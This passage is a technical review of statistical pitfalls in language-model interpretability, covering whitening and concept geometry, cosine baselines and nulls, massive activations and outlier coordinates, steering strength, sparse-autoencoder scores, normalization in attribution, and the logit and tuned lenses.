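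If there are no more tokens than dimensions and their vectors are linearly independent, U is square and U Uᵀ is the identity matrix. Every token is then exactly orthogonal to every other, whatever the words mean. (Centering adds a small correction, because centered vectors must sum to zero.)

Gemma has about 125 tokens per dimension, so they cannot all be orthogonal. But U Uᵀ is then a projection onto n dimensions, and its squared entries always add up to n. If the whitened tokens are equally long, the root-mean-square cosine between them is

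√((k − n) / (n(k − 1))),

or 0.022 for Gemma. Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions have the same value. Whitening therefore makes the typical pair of tokens about as orthogonal as a random pair, even if the original vectors all pointed in similar directions. Related words can still have high cosines, since they make up a small share of all pairs.

When tokens are nearly orthogonal, nested word lists are enough to produce the hierarchical pattern. Suppose all tokens are orthogonal with length 1, and each category's vector is the average of its words. The parent has M words, and the child has m of them. Each of the m shared words adds 1/(mM) to the dot product of the two averages, so that dot product is 1/M. The parent's squared length is also 1/M, so the dot product of the parent with "child minus parent" is exactly 0. This holds whatever the words mean, as in an example from Park and colleagues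 where the parent is {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond} and the child is {dog, sandwich, running}. The final version of their paper includes a similar proof.

Without whitening, Gemma's cosines were not close to 0. Park and colleagues justify whitening partly by noting that one can transform the unembeddings and apply a compensating transformation to the final activations without changing any prediction. Raw angles therefore have no special status, but neither do angles after any other invertible transformation, so choosing whitening requires a further argument. They argue that concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes, should be orthogonal, and that whitening approximately achieves this.

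### The reply and later tests

Kiho Park, the first author of the original paper, replied that the critics' emotion plot showed joy words in a plane defined by sadness and emotion in general, without using an estimated vector for joy. When Park estimated the joy and sadness vectors from the critics' word lists, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the standard deviation for random vectors in 2,048 dimensions. The two vectors were therefore not orthogonal, but they also did not point in the opposite directions that the critics had expected. According to the critics, the original team argued that some contexts should make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so the vectors need not point in opposite directions.

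Park agreed that the first version had too few baselines, and the revised paper added several. One replaced the parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine moved far from 0, as expected for unrelated categories in high dimension. If the child vector c and the random parent vector p are orthogonal and equally long, the angle between c − p and p is 135°, which gives a cosine of −0.71. High dimension alone therefore cannot explain the values near 0 for true parents. Nested word lists still could, because a random parent usually lacks the child's words.

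To address this, another baseline shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens but kept the word lists. The cosines stayed near 0, so the original result did not require any relation between vectors and meanings. Park and colleagues then estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the child's list was no longer contained in the parent's. The real vectors still gave cosines near 0, but the shuffled ones moved to around −0.2. For orthogonal tokens and a child with half of its parent's words, the averaging argument above predicts −0.24. The real vectors evidently stayed near 0 because words in the same category share a component that remains when the samples differ.

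Results on held-out words support the same conclusion. Park and colleagues scaled the projections so that a word in a category should score 1 and a word outside it 0. Held-out members scored near 1 for most categories, but near 0 after shuffling. The original plots could not establish this because they showed the words used to compute the vectors, and a direction can fit those words as easily as a probe fits random labels.

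The revised evidence shows that the unembeddings reflect the WordNet hierarchy, but not why. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from the observation that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. They built artificial embeddings in which similarity depended only on distance in the hierarchy and decayed exponentially with that distance, at a rate fitted to co-occurrence data. These embeddings also had cosines near 0 between "child minus parent" and "parent", while shuffling the parents gave clearly different values. The pattern therefore does not require a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Nava and Wyart also claim that function does not drive this organization, but their experiment cannot establish this because showing that word statistics are sufficient does not rule out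 other causes.

The pattern is also absent from some hierarchies. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) applied the same kind of estimator to activations from two reasoning models on texts about mathematical structures. For 120 pairs of a structure and one of its ancestors, the cosine was −0.67 to −0.68, compared with −0.70 for random parents. Under hierarchical orthogonality, the child's vector contains the parent's, so the cosine between them should be clearly positive. The two vectors were instead nearly orthogonal, which is evidence against the claimed structure.

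### High cosines between unrelated inputs

Activations are anisotropic, meaning that they tend to point in similar directions, so unrelated inputs can look almost identical by cosine similarity. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured this in ten models in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*. They averaged the activations over each question's tokens and compared unrelated English questions. The mean cosine similarity ranged from 0.79 in Aya-Expanse-8B to 0.98 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and it exceeded 0.90 in all five Qwen models. Averaging over tokens probably raises these values, because it cancels differences between tokens and keeps what they have in common.

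To make models comparable, they subtracted the random-pair average μ from each cosine s and rescaled the result:

corrected similarity = (s − μ) / (1 − μ).

Rescaling cosine similarity as (cosine − μ) / (1 − μ), where μ is the average cosine of random pairs, gives unrelated inputs an average score of 0 and identical ones a score of 1. A raw cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.76 in Aya-Expanse-8B but only 0.26 in Qwen3.5-9B, where μ is 0.932. In Qwen3-30B-A3B it becomes −1.39, so two inputs with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than a typical unrelated pair. The correction is unstable when μ is near 1 because it magnifies small fluctuations. In Qwen3-30B-A3B it multiplies every difference by 48, so a change of 0.01 in the raw cosine shifts the score by almost 0.5. Researchers should therefore report the spread of the random pairs as well as their average.

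The other common remedy is centering, which subtracts the average activation from every activation. Suppose each activation is a shared vector m plus an individual part z that is perpendicular to m and has a fixed length. Two unrelated activations then have a cosine of |m|²/(|m|² + |z|²), so a baseline of 0.93 means that m is about 3.6 times as long as z. Centering removes m, and the cosine of what remains is exactly (s − μ)/(1 − μ), where s is the original cosine and μ is the baseline. Real activations vary in length and share more than one direction, so the two corrections can disagree. Centering can then change which pairs are most similar, which subtracting a single baseline never does.

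The average subtracted to center concept vectors should come from a large, varied sample. If a researcher centers five vectors of similar length on their own average, the centered vectors sum to zero, which forces the average cosine between them to about −0.25. With only two vectors, the cosine is exactly −1, so any two concepts look like perfect opposites.

A difference of means cancels the shared component m, because m is present in both averages. The resulting directions still tend to lie where activations vary most, so chance alignments between them are larger than the 1/√d expected if they were spread evenly over the d-dimensional space.

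### Effective dimension

The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a set of activations effectively uses. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal axes, then

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The ratio is d when all d variances are equal and 1 when all the variance lies along one axis. Variances of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give (3 + 1 + 1 + 1)² / (3² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 36/12 = 3.

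The participation ratio, PR = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, determines roughly how large a chance cosine will be. For two independent random vectors with mean zero and this covariance, the average squared dot product is Σλᵢ², and the product of their average squared lengths is (Σλᵢ)². Dividing the first by the second gives 1/PR, so the typical size of the cosine is about 1/√PR, or 1/√d when all d directions have the same variance. In a 4,096-dimensional space with a participation ratio of 15, chance cosines are around 0.26 in size. A researcher who used 1/√4,096 would count a cosine of 0.3 as 19 standard deviations from zero, although it is only slightly larger than a typical chance cosine.

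A small sample also lowers the participation ratio, which cannot exceed the number of examples minus one. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) therefore compares the ratio with a reference computed after shuffling each coordinate separately across examples, which preserves each coordinate's variance but destroys the correlations between coordinates. At the control token where the study measured refusal, the ratio was 4 to 8% of this reference in four models. In the three models also measured at the request's tokens, the ratio there was 2.6 to 9.4 times as high as at the control token.

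### A positive control below the null

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether directions such as the refusal direction lie inside a "moral subspace" of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, defined by three difference-of-means directions from datasets about morality. The score is the length of a unit direction's projection onto this subspace, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete containment. As a positive control, the study projected held-out moral directions in the same way.

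At the control token just before the model's reply, the positive control scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with the same covariance as the activations. The participation ratio there was 14.7, and in that many dimensions a random direction typically has a projection of √(3/14.7) = 0.45 onto a three-dimensional subspace. In 4,096 isotropic dimensions, the typical projection would be 0.027, so compared with that baseline the same scores would have looked like very strong evidence of moral content.

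The moral directions projected about as much as typical random directions, which is enough to disqualify the test. Reblitz-Richardson describes them as projecting less than random ones, but this is too strong because 0.557 is near the top of the random range and 0.45 is near its middle. A low score for the refusal direction at this token would not have shown that refusal is independent of morality, because known moral directions did not stand out there either. Nor would it have shown that the token carries no moral information. The study instead marks the position as invalid for this measurement. Outlier coordinates did not cause the result, since the largest one held just 0.2% of the variance.

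A test can still work at a position with a low participation ratio. At the corresponding token in GPT-OSS-20B, the positive control exceeded the null even though the ratio was between about 9 and 13. A low ratio is therefore a reason to check the positive control, which shows whether the test works.

Reblitz-Richardson also argues that cosines between decision directions remain usable at these tokens. In OLMo, the cosine between refusal and moral judgment was at most 0.10 in size, against a 95th percentile of 0.41 for random directions, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as active separation. But if the random cosines are roughly normally distributed, about a third of them would be that close to 0. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine was 0.32, larger than most random values but below their 95th percentile of 0.42. These results are compatible with separation, but they are also what one would expect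 from unrelated directions. With so few effective dimensions, the test can detect strong alignment but provides little evidence of its absence.

### Choosing a null

The choice of null depends on the claim, since each one preserves some properties of the data and removes others.

| Null | How to build it | What it can rule out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Draw directions uniformly in all d dimensions | Chance alignment of arbitrary directions | Too lenient about high cosines when activations are anisotropic |
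| Covariance-matched | Draw directions with the covariance of activations from the same layer and token position | Alignment caused by unequal variance | A few outlier coordinates can make it useless |
| Shuffled-concept | Reassign words or examples to concepts and repeat the full estimate | Patterns caused by list sizes, nesting or the estimator | Misses real correlations with the wrong attribute |
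| Untrained-model | Repeat the analysis with random weights | Patterns caused by architecture and preprocessing | Lacks the anisotropy that training creates |

A sensible first step is to run a positive control at the exact layer and token position planned for the measurement. If the control does not stand out from a covariance-matched null, the researcher should try another position or measurement before testing the concept of interest. Calculating the participation ratio at the same time shows whether low effective dimension is a likely reason for the failure.

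The isotropic null is a quick screen for claims that two directions are aligned. A cosine that doesn't exceed it is not evidence of alignment, and one that does still needs a stricter comparison, usually with the covariance-matched null. For differences of means, shuffling the labels often serves the same purpose, because the difference between the means of two random groups of activations has a covariance proportional to that of the activations themselves. Shuffling also doesn't assume a particular distribution. A claim that directions are unusually orthogonal requires observed cosines closer to 0 than the null predicts, which usually takes many pairs to establish.

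If the claim is about meaning, as with the WordNet hierarchy, the shuffled-concept null is essential. The researcher has to decide which relationships between the word lists to preserve when shuffling. Keeping the lists nested shows what geometry nesting produces by itself, while sampling each category's words independently shows whether any of that geometry remains without nesting. The researcher should also test the vectors on held-out words, for both the real and the shuffled categories.

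A claim that training created the pattern also requires testing an untrained model with the same whitening or centering. If the trained model passes, a claim that it has a special mechanism for hierarchies still requires comparing it with embeddings built from word co-occurrence.

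## Large norms and outlier coordinates that distort measurements

The covariance-matched null fails when a few coordinates account for most of the covariance. This is common because in many language models a handful of coordinates reach values thousands of times larger than the rest. Any score built from lengths, dot products or variances mostly reflects those coordinates. Activation norms also grow with depth, which distorts comparisons between layers even when no single coordinate stands out.

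### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named these extreme values "massive activations", using "activation" to mean one entry of the vector rather than the whole vector. An entry counts as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry was about 2,600 and the median 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 entries for a short sentence were massive, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or newline. They appeared abruptly in layer 2, kept nearly the same values until layer 30, and then shrank. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occurred only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also had them at words such as "and" and "of".

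The tokens that carry massive activations are usually attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention regardless of their content. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found in Qwen3-4B that the whole vector at such a token points in nearly the same direction for different inputs. Comparing two prompts at that token can therefore give a cosine similarity near 1 even if the prompts are unrelated.

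Training produces this pattern. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. In Pythia-160M, the share was 5% at the embedding, 59% after layer 2, 93% after layer 3 and 6% after the final normalization. In untrained copies, the share was about 5% or less throughout.

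### What one coordinate does to a score

Suppose two vectors both have the value 100 in one coordinate and independent standard normal values in the other 4,095. The shared coordinate adds 10,000 to their dot product, and the others together add roughly 0. Each vector has a squared length of about 10,000 + 4,095, so their cosine similarity is about 10,000/14,095 = 0.71, compared with about 0 without the shared coordinate.

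Centering solves this problem if the coordinate is 100 at every token, but not if it is large at only some tokens. A coordinate that equals *a* on a fraction *p* of tokens and is near 0 elsewhere has variance *p*(1 − *p*)*a*². If it equals 1,000 at the first token of every 128-token passage, its variance is about 7,750, compared with 4,095 for all the other coordinates combined. Fewer than 1% of tokens account for 65% of the variance, and the first principal component mostly indicates whether a token comes first in its passage.

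Massive activations vary across inputs, so a difference of means does not fully cancel them. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest had a standard deviation of 141 across inputs, compared with 0.3 for a median-sized entry. If a researcher randomly split 200 activation vectors containing this massive activation into two equal classes, the difference of means would typically be about 20 in that coordinate and have a length of only about 3 across the ordinary coordinates combined.

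Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, found this effect when they computed a negation direction separately for English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. In Gemma-3-4B, the four directions looked almost identical, with an average cosine of 0.96 between languages, largely because one coordinate held 86 to 93% of each direction's squared length. Setting that coordinate to zero lowered the average cosine to 0.64. This is consistent with the original figure, since if the coordinate holds 89% of the squared length of two directions and has the same sign in both, their original cosine should be 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.64 = 0.96.

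Zeroing an outlier coordinate can also raise a cosine. In Gemma-3-1B, the outlier accounted for 0.2% to 53% of the negation direction's squared length, depending on the language, and zeroing it raised the average cosine between languages from 0.54 to 0.64. After this correction, the averages for all six models in the study fell between 0.64 and 0.68. The languages share a negation direction to a substantial degree, and the apparent differences between Gemma and the other models came almost entirely from one coordinate.

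### Saturated nulls

If one direction accounts for nearly all the variance, almost all covariance-matched random directions point roughly along it or opposite to it, so most pairs of these random directions have a cosine similarity near 1 or −1.

Reblitz-Richardson found this saturation at content tokens in two of three models. The table gives the 95th percentile of the absolute cosine between random directions, along with the participation ratio (the estimate of effective dimension) before and after standardization. Standardizing means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

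| Model | Top coordinate's share of variance | Random cosine, 95th percentile | Participation ratio, raw | Participation ratio, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 0.995 | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.90 | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.4% | 0.26 | 43 | 94 |

With a threshold of 0.995, almost no real alignment could pass. Two moral directions in Qwen2.5-7B had a cosine of 0.90, which looks like strong agreement but is below the null's 95th percentile. A saturated null can also cause the opposite error, since two unrelated directions with a cosine of 0.05 would look unusually well separated.

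The outlier in these models spans several coordinates. A participation ratio of 1.0 means the first principal component holds at least 95% of the variance, and a ratio of 1.5 means it holds between 67 and 82%. Both figures are well above the top coordinate's share, so the component must include other coordinates too. Removing only the largest coordinate would leave much of the distortion in place.

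The outlier also appears only at certain token positions. It was absent at the control token just before Llama's reply, where the null was only 0.148 and fell to 0.114 after standardization, although the participation ratio was low (10.2), as it was at OLMo's control token. Researchers therefore cannot use a variance share measured at one position to determine whether another position needs correction.

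### Norm growth and steering strength

The norm of the residual stream tends to grow with depth. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) found that it grew by a factor of 4.3 across the layers they analyzed in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. They also report per-layer growth factors of 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326, respectively. At 1.326 per layer, the norm would grow by a factor of 4.4 in just over five layers, so growth across Qwen's 36 layers is probably uneven.

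If activations keep the same arrangement but become 4.4 times as long in deeper layers, every distance between them grows by a factor of 4.4, and every squared distance by about 19. A plot of the distance between activations for positive and negative reviews would then rise with depth even if the model separated them no better. Reblitz-Richardson made this kind of error in an earlier paper, which reported a late-to-early ratio of 7 to 15 for a fragility measure. After dividing by the typical size of the activations, the ratio fell to about 2, and an apparent decline during training disappeared. Reblitz-Richardson does not treat the remaining factor of 2 as real, because the correction adjusts for scale but not for the shape of the covariance.

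Normalization makes a fixed steering vector count for less when the residual stream is longer. Suppose the stream has length 50 at an early layer and 220 at a later one. Adding a vector of length 20 at right angles to the stream turns its direction by 22 degrees at the early layer but only 5 at the later one. A weaker steering effect at the later layer therefore wouldn't show whether that layer represents the concept. Stream length also differs between models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that unscaled steering vectors ranged from 12 to 27% of the stream's length across Qwen3 models, which contributed to a false trend with model size.

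The usual remedy is to report relative strength, defined by Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, as

η = (length of the added vector) / (average length of the unsteered stream at that layer).

Sink tokens can distort this average. If one token in 128 has length 3,000 and the others have length 20, the mean is 43, so an η of 0.5 would add a vector longer than an ordinary activation. Using the median avoids this. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead scales the vector to each token's own length.

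Equal relative strengths can still disrupt a model to different degrees. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), the stream had a length of 244 to 391, while the differences between emotional and neutral inputs had lengths of only 33 to 59. Adding a vector as long as the stream would have made a change about seven times as large as any contrast in the data. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled the added vector with the activation norm, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients produced incoherent text at layer 24. Researchers should therefore report the natural difference between the classes as well as η, and compare layers over a range of strengths.

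### Reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders

The usual reconstruction score for a sparse autoencoder is variance explained, which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the total variance. If w is the first principal component's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction is

U_total = w × U_first + (1 − w) × U_rest,

where U_first is the unexplained fraction along that component and U_rest is the unexplained fraction in all other directions. Delisle and Tan found that their autoencoders reconstructed the first component almost perfectly. The first term therefore nearly vanishes, and U_rest is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error.

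For Qwen2.5-7B, the total variance was about 890 times the variance outside the first principal component, so the first component accounted for 99.89% of the total. A baseline that stored only each token's position along that component would therefore explain 99.89% of the variance. The autoencoder explained 99.96%, but it left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

The effect on published dictionaries depends on preprocessing. OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries rescale each activation before encoding it, and U_rest was only 1.03 times U_total in the rescaled space but 10.9 times U_total in the original units. Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries for Qwen models, was trained without extremely long activations. One of these dictionaries, for layer 30 of Qwen3-8B-Base, explained 93% of the variance over all tokens. That fell to 72% when Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of tokens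 with the longest activations, about one per 128-token passage, which the dictionary's training had also left out.

Total variance explained can also rank methods in the wrong order. Compared with a standard autoencoder, one trained on whitened Qwen2.5-7B activations had 39% lower U_rest (the error outside the first component) but 2.4 times the total error. When Delisle and Tan inserted the reconstructions into the model, its next-token loss was lower with whitening (2.465) than without (2.505). On this evidence, U_rest was a better guide to next-token loss than total error was.

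They propose removing the first component before training the autoencoder and adding it back, unchanged, to the reconstruction. This reduced U_rest by 34% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 1 to 5% in the other models, partly because in three of the models, standard autoencoders used about 63 of their 64 active latents on the outlier component at tokens with massive activations.

### Detecting and correcting the distortion

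Before interpreting a cosine, distance or variance score, a researcher should report the share of variance in the top coordinate and in the first principal component, using activations from the same layer and token position. If either share is large, the researcher should exclude sink tokens and measure again. How much this helps varies. In Delisle and Tan's tests, dropping the first token reduced the first component's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama, it fell only to 91% when the tokenizer did not add its usual start marker.

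Excluding tokens with unusually large activation norms removes attention sinks wherever they occur. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, a cutoff of ten times the median norm reduced the first principal component's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. A similar cutoff was not enough in Qwen2.5-7B, where the reconstruction errors on the remaining tokens imply that the first component still held at least 95% of the variance.

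Reblitz-Richardson's main correction is to standardize every coordinate and then recompute both the directions and the null. The means and standard deviations should come from activations with the same prompt format and token position, excluding sink tokens. Otherwise, in the example with a value of 1,000 at every first token, the coordinate's standard deviation would be 88 even though it varies by only 1 at ordinary tokens. However, standardization gives a noisy coordinate the same weight as an informative one and can shrink a real high-variance direction. A second correction is to project out each coordinate that holds more than 5% of the variance, which leaves the relative scale of the others unchanged.

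A conclusion is more credible if it holds for both raw and standardized activations, as it did in OLMo-3. In a model with a severe outlier, the raw result may be meaningless, so it is more useful to compare two corrections, standardizing the activations and projecting out the outliers. These corrections disagreed when Reblitz-Richardson measured the refusal direction's overlap with the moral subspace. Standardization gave refusal more overlap than the control directions (0.20 versus 0.10), while projecting out the outliers gave it less (0.21 versus 0.45 to 0.55). Reblitz-Richardson recommends changing the token position or prompt format in such cases, since neither correction can be trusted.

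### Removing outliers that the model needs

One objection to these corrections is that the model's performance depends on massive activations. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, but replacing them with their mean values left accuracy unchanged. The model depends on these values being present, but they carry almost no information about the particular input.

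Researchers disagree about why models develop massive activations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) summarizes one explanation, that they create attention sinks, which keep information from different tokens from mixing too much. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that massive activations stabilize gradients during training, and found that a modified architecture could suppress these activations while keeping the sinks. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) attribute the association between sinks and massive activations largely to the common practice of normalizing before each block.

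*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested whether outlier coordinates arise because the residual stream has to serve as both workspace and output. Vemula trained small transformers with a separate, protected output stream, and an outlier appeared there too. At 290 million parameters, the largest coordinate was 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in a standard transformer. Vemula interprets the outlier's appearance in the output stream as evidence that the model needs it. But the output stream accumulates content from the workspace through a map that starts out as the identity, and the outlier was in the same coordinate in both streams, so the model may have copied it from the workspace. Normalizing attention's query and key vectors also reduced the ratio to 7 with little change in loss, which suggests that the model does not need the outlier to be so large.

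Whatever function outlier coordinates serve, a researcher can remove them from a calculation without removing them from the model. Nguyen and colleagues zeroed the outlier coordinate when computing cosines but left it in place for steering. They also tested whether it contributed to steering by zeroing it in the negation direction and rescaling the direction to its original length. On average, the success rate changed by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that the coordinate does not carry negation, but the rescaling made the rest of the direction about three times as strong in Gemma-3-4B, which could have masked a small contribution. Omitting the rescaling would give a cleaner test.

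An autoencoder trained without outliers can raise the model's loss more when its reconstructions replace the model's activations. Delisle and Tan trained one for GPT-2 on data that excluded the activations with the largest norms, and it reconstructed ordinary tokens slightly better than a standard autoencoder did. But when they used its reconstructions at every token, the model's loss rose to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard autoencoder. Removing outliers is also inappropriate when the claim concerns attention sinks or what the model stores at its first token, because the outliers are part of the mechanism under study.

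## Measurements that depend on the model's architecture and the software used

Formulas for interpreting activations usually assume a particular transformer architecture. On a model with a different architecture, the same code often still runs and returns a plausible number, but the number measures something else. Seemingly minor software choices, such as numerical precision, can also change a result.

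### Where a model normalizes

Normalization divides a vector by the typical size of its coordinates. In the common version, RMSNorm,

norm(x) = γ ⊙ x / rms(x),

where rms(x) is the square root of the mean squared coordinate, γ holds a learned weight for each coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. LayerNorm, an older version, also subtracts the mean and adds a learned bias. Only the division matters here, since researchers can fold the other steps into neighboring weights, as Heimersheim (2024) explains in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*.

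Models apply this step in different places. In the table, F is an attention or MLP block.

| Place | Update | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Before the block (GPT-2, Llama, Qwen) | x + F(norm(x)) | The block adds its raw output |
| After the block (OLMo-2, OLMo-3) | x + norm(F(x)) | The block adds a rescaled output |
| After the addition (the original transformer) | norm(x + F(x)) | Every layer rescales all earlier contributions |

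The first two designs also normalize once more before the unembedding. Some methods cover only the first design. For example, He, Ge and colleagues traced a board-game model's outputs back to earlier features by treating normalization as linear, and they restricted their method to models that normalize a block's input (*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024).

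### Attribution with a fixed scale

Direct logit attribution divides a token's logit among the components that wrote to the residual stream. Let r be the final residual stream vector, c one component's contribution, σ(r) the normalization scale, and w the token's unembedding vector with the normalization weights folded in. The logit is w·r/σ(r). The researcher treats σ(r) as fixed and assigns each component the share w·c/σ(r). The shares add up to the logit.

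Removing the component would also change the scale. Its direct effect on the logit is therefore

w·r/σ(r) − w·(r − c)/σ(r − c).

Suppose w·r is 20, w·c is 2 and the scale is 5. The logit is 4, and the component's share is 0.4. If removing the component lowers the scale to 4.5, the new logit is 18/4.5 = 4, so the direct effect is 0. This happens when c is a tenth of r, because normalization cancels any change in length. The share is a valid way to divide up the logit, but it does not predict the effect of removing the component.

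Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found that shares and direct effects for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small differed on average by 49% of the size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval: 30 to 66%). When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to work with a constant scale, the discrepancy fell to 0, as the algebra requires. A control model with the same amount of fine-tuning but ordinary normalization had a discrepancy of 58%.

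These figures apply to the logits of single tokens. The error is

w·(r − c) × (1/σ(r) − 1/σ(r − c)).

For the difference between two tokens' logits, w is the difference between their unembedding vectors. If the rest of the model contributes about equally to both logits, the first factor is close to 0, and so is the error.

A fixed scale can also hide components that act mainly through the scale. Three neurons in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Medium have large output weights, and their output lengthens the residual stream, which shrinks all the logits and makes the model less confident. The neurons look unimportant under attribution because they also push all logits by about the same amount, and a uniform push leaves the probabilities unchanged. When Baroni and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, the loss changed in the original model but not in the constant-scale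 version.

Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching, was no more accurate in the constant-scale GPT-2 Small than in the fine-tuned control, so normalization is not the only source of error in such approximations.

### A threefold overshoot in OLMo-3

In September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson reported a larger error in an analysis of which attention heads and MLP blocks in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct write the refusal direction into the residual stream. The calculation projected the embedding and each component's raw output onto that direction, summed these projections, and divided the sum by the stream's actual projection at the chosen layer. This ratio should have been 1, but it was 3.05.

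OLMo-3 normalizes a block's output before adding it to the stream. The calculation had left this step out, so it used raw outputs that were larger than what the model added. To correct this, the researcher adds up the block's raw output x, computes the gain γ/√(mean(x²) + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and multiplies every head's contribution by that gain. The correction is exact because the gain at any one token is a fixed number for each coordinate, and it brought the ratio to 0.9999.

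Dividing every contribution by 3.05 would not have corrected the error, because the inflation differed between components. The MLP blocks' share of the total rose from 0.23 to 0.384 after the correction. If both figures are shares of the summed writes, the original calculation had inflated the MLP contributions by a factor of about 1.8 and everything else by about 3.8. Ranking components by raw contribution would have overstated the importance of attention.

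The program already had a reconstruction check, but it only required the ratio to be at least 0.90. That minimum catches omitted components, which make the sum too small, but not a skipped normalization or a double-counted component, which make it too large. Reblitz-Richardson now requires a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10.

Even a two-sided check can miss errors, because an inflated attention term can offset a missing MLP term. Checking each block separately and comparing whole vectors, rather than projections onto one direction, makes this cancellation less likely. A correct sum is also weak evidence about the effects of removing a component, as the shares in GPT-2 Small illustrate.

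### The logit lens in different model families

In a model that normalizes before each block, applying the logit lens is equivalent to setting the output of every later block to zero. The result resembles the model's final prediction only if the intermediate layer already uses the same coordinates as the unembedding and the later blocks' outputs would not have changed the prediction much.

These conditions hold better in some model families than in others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token rather than a plausible next word. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically favored some tokens. At most layers, its average distribution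 over the vocabulary differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. By comparison, the average final distributions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, two models of very different size, differ by 0.0068 bits.

The logit lens can misread intermediate layers, partly because later blocks may add outputs whose average is far from zero. The final layers depend on that constant contribution, which the logit lens omits. Outlier coordinates that appear in only some layers also distort the reading, and the directions in which activations vary change gradually with depth.

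The tuned lens corrects for these differences with a trained "translator" at each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b).

Training adjusts the matrix A and vector b so that the reading matches the model's final output distribution as closely as possible. This training greatly reduced the bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B and made the readings more accurate in every model family that Belrose and colleagues tested.

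But a translator trained to predict the final answer may supply part of that answer. Suppose a model is completing "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", and an intermediate layer has identified Mars but not yet retrieved its color. The translator can reduce its training error by mapping the direction for "Mars" to "red", so the reading shows "red" at a layer where the model has only identified Mars. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) cites an observation that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" of intermediate representations in this way.

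Belrose and colleagues train the translator on the model's own outputs rather than on correct answers, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts the model lacks. The translator can still learn to predict what later layers will compute. They also found that directions important to the tuned lens tended to influence the model's output disproportionately. This is good evidence that the lens and the model use similar features, but it doesn't establish when the model reaches its answer.

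The choice of lens does not always matter. In an exploratory test on yes-or-no questions, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens and found no sign of a significant effect on its results.

### When a lens finds nothing

Researchers can check whether a negative reading is credible by testing the method on a model with known contents. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) applied the logit lens to models trained to have particular quirks. In a 16-layer OLMo model, readings at layer 7 were at or below the noise level in nearly every case, while layers 14 and 15 often gave a clear signal. Reading only the middle layer would have suggested that the training left no trace.

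The last layer provides another positive control, because the logit lens should reproduce the model's own next-token prediction there. This control reveals a problem in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), which compared the logit lens with steering on 12 tasks in six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. On one task, steering made Llama-3.1-8B name a country's capital correctly up to 88% of the time. Yet even after steering, the right token was among the lens's top ten in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer, when at the last layer it should have been there at least as often as the model output it.

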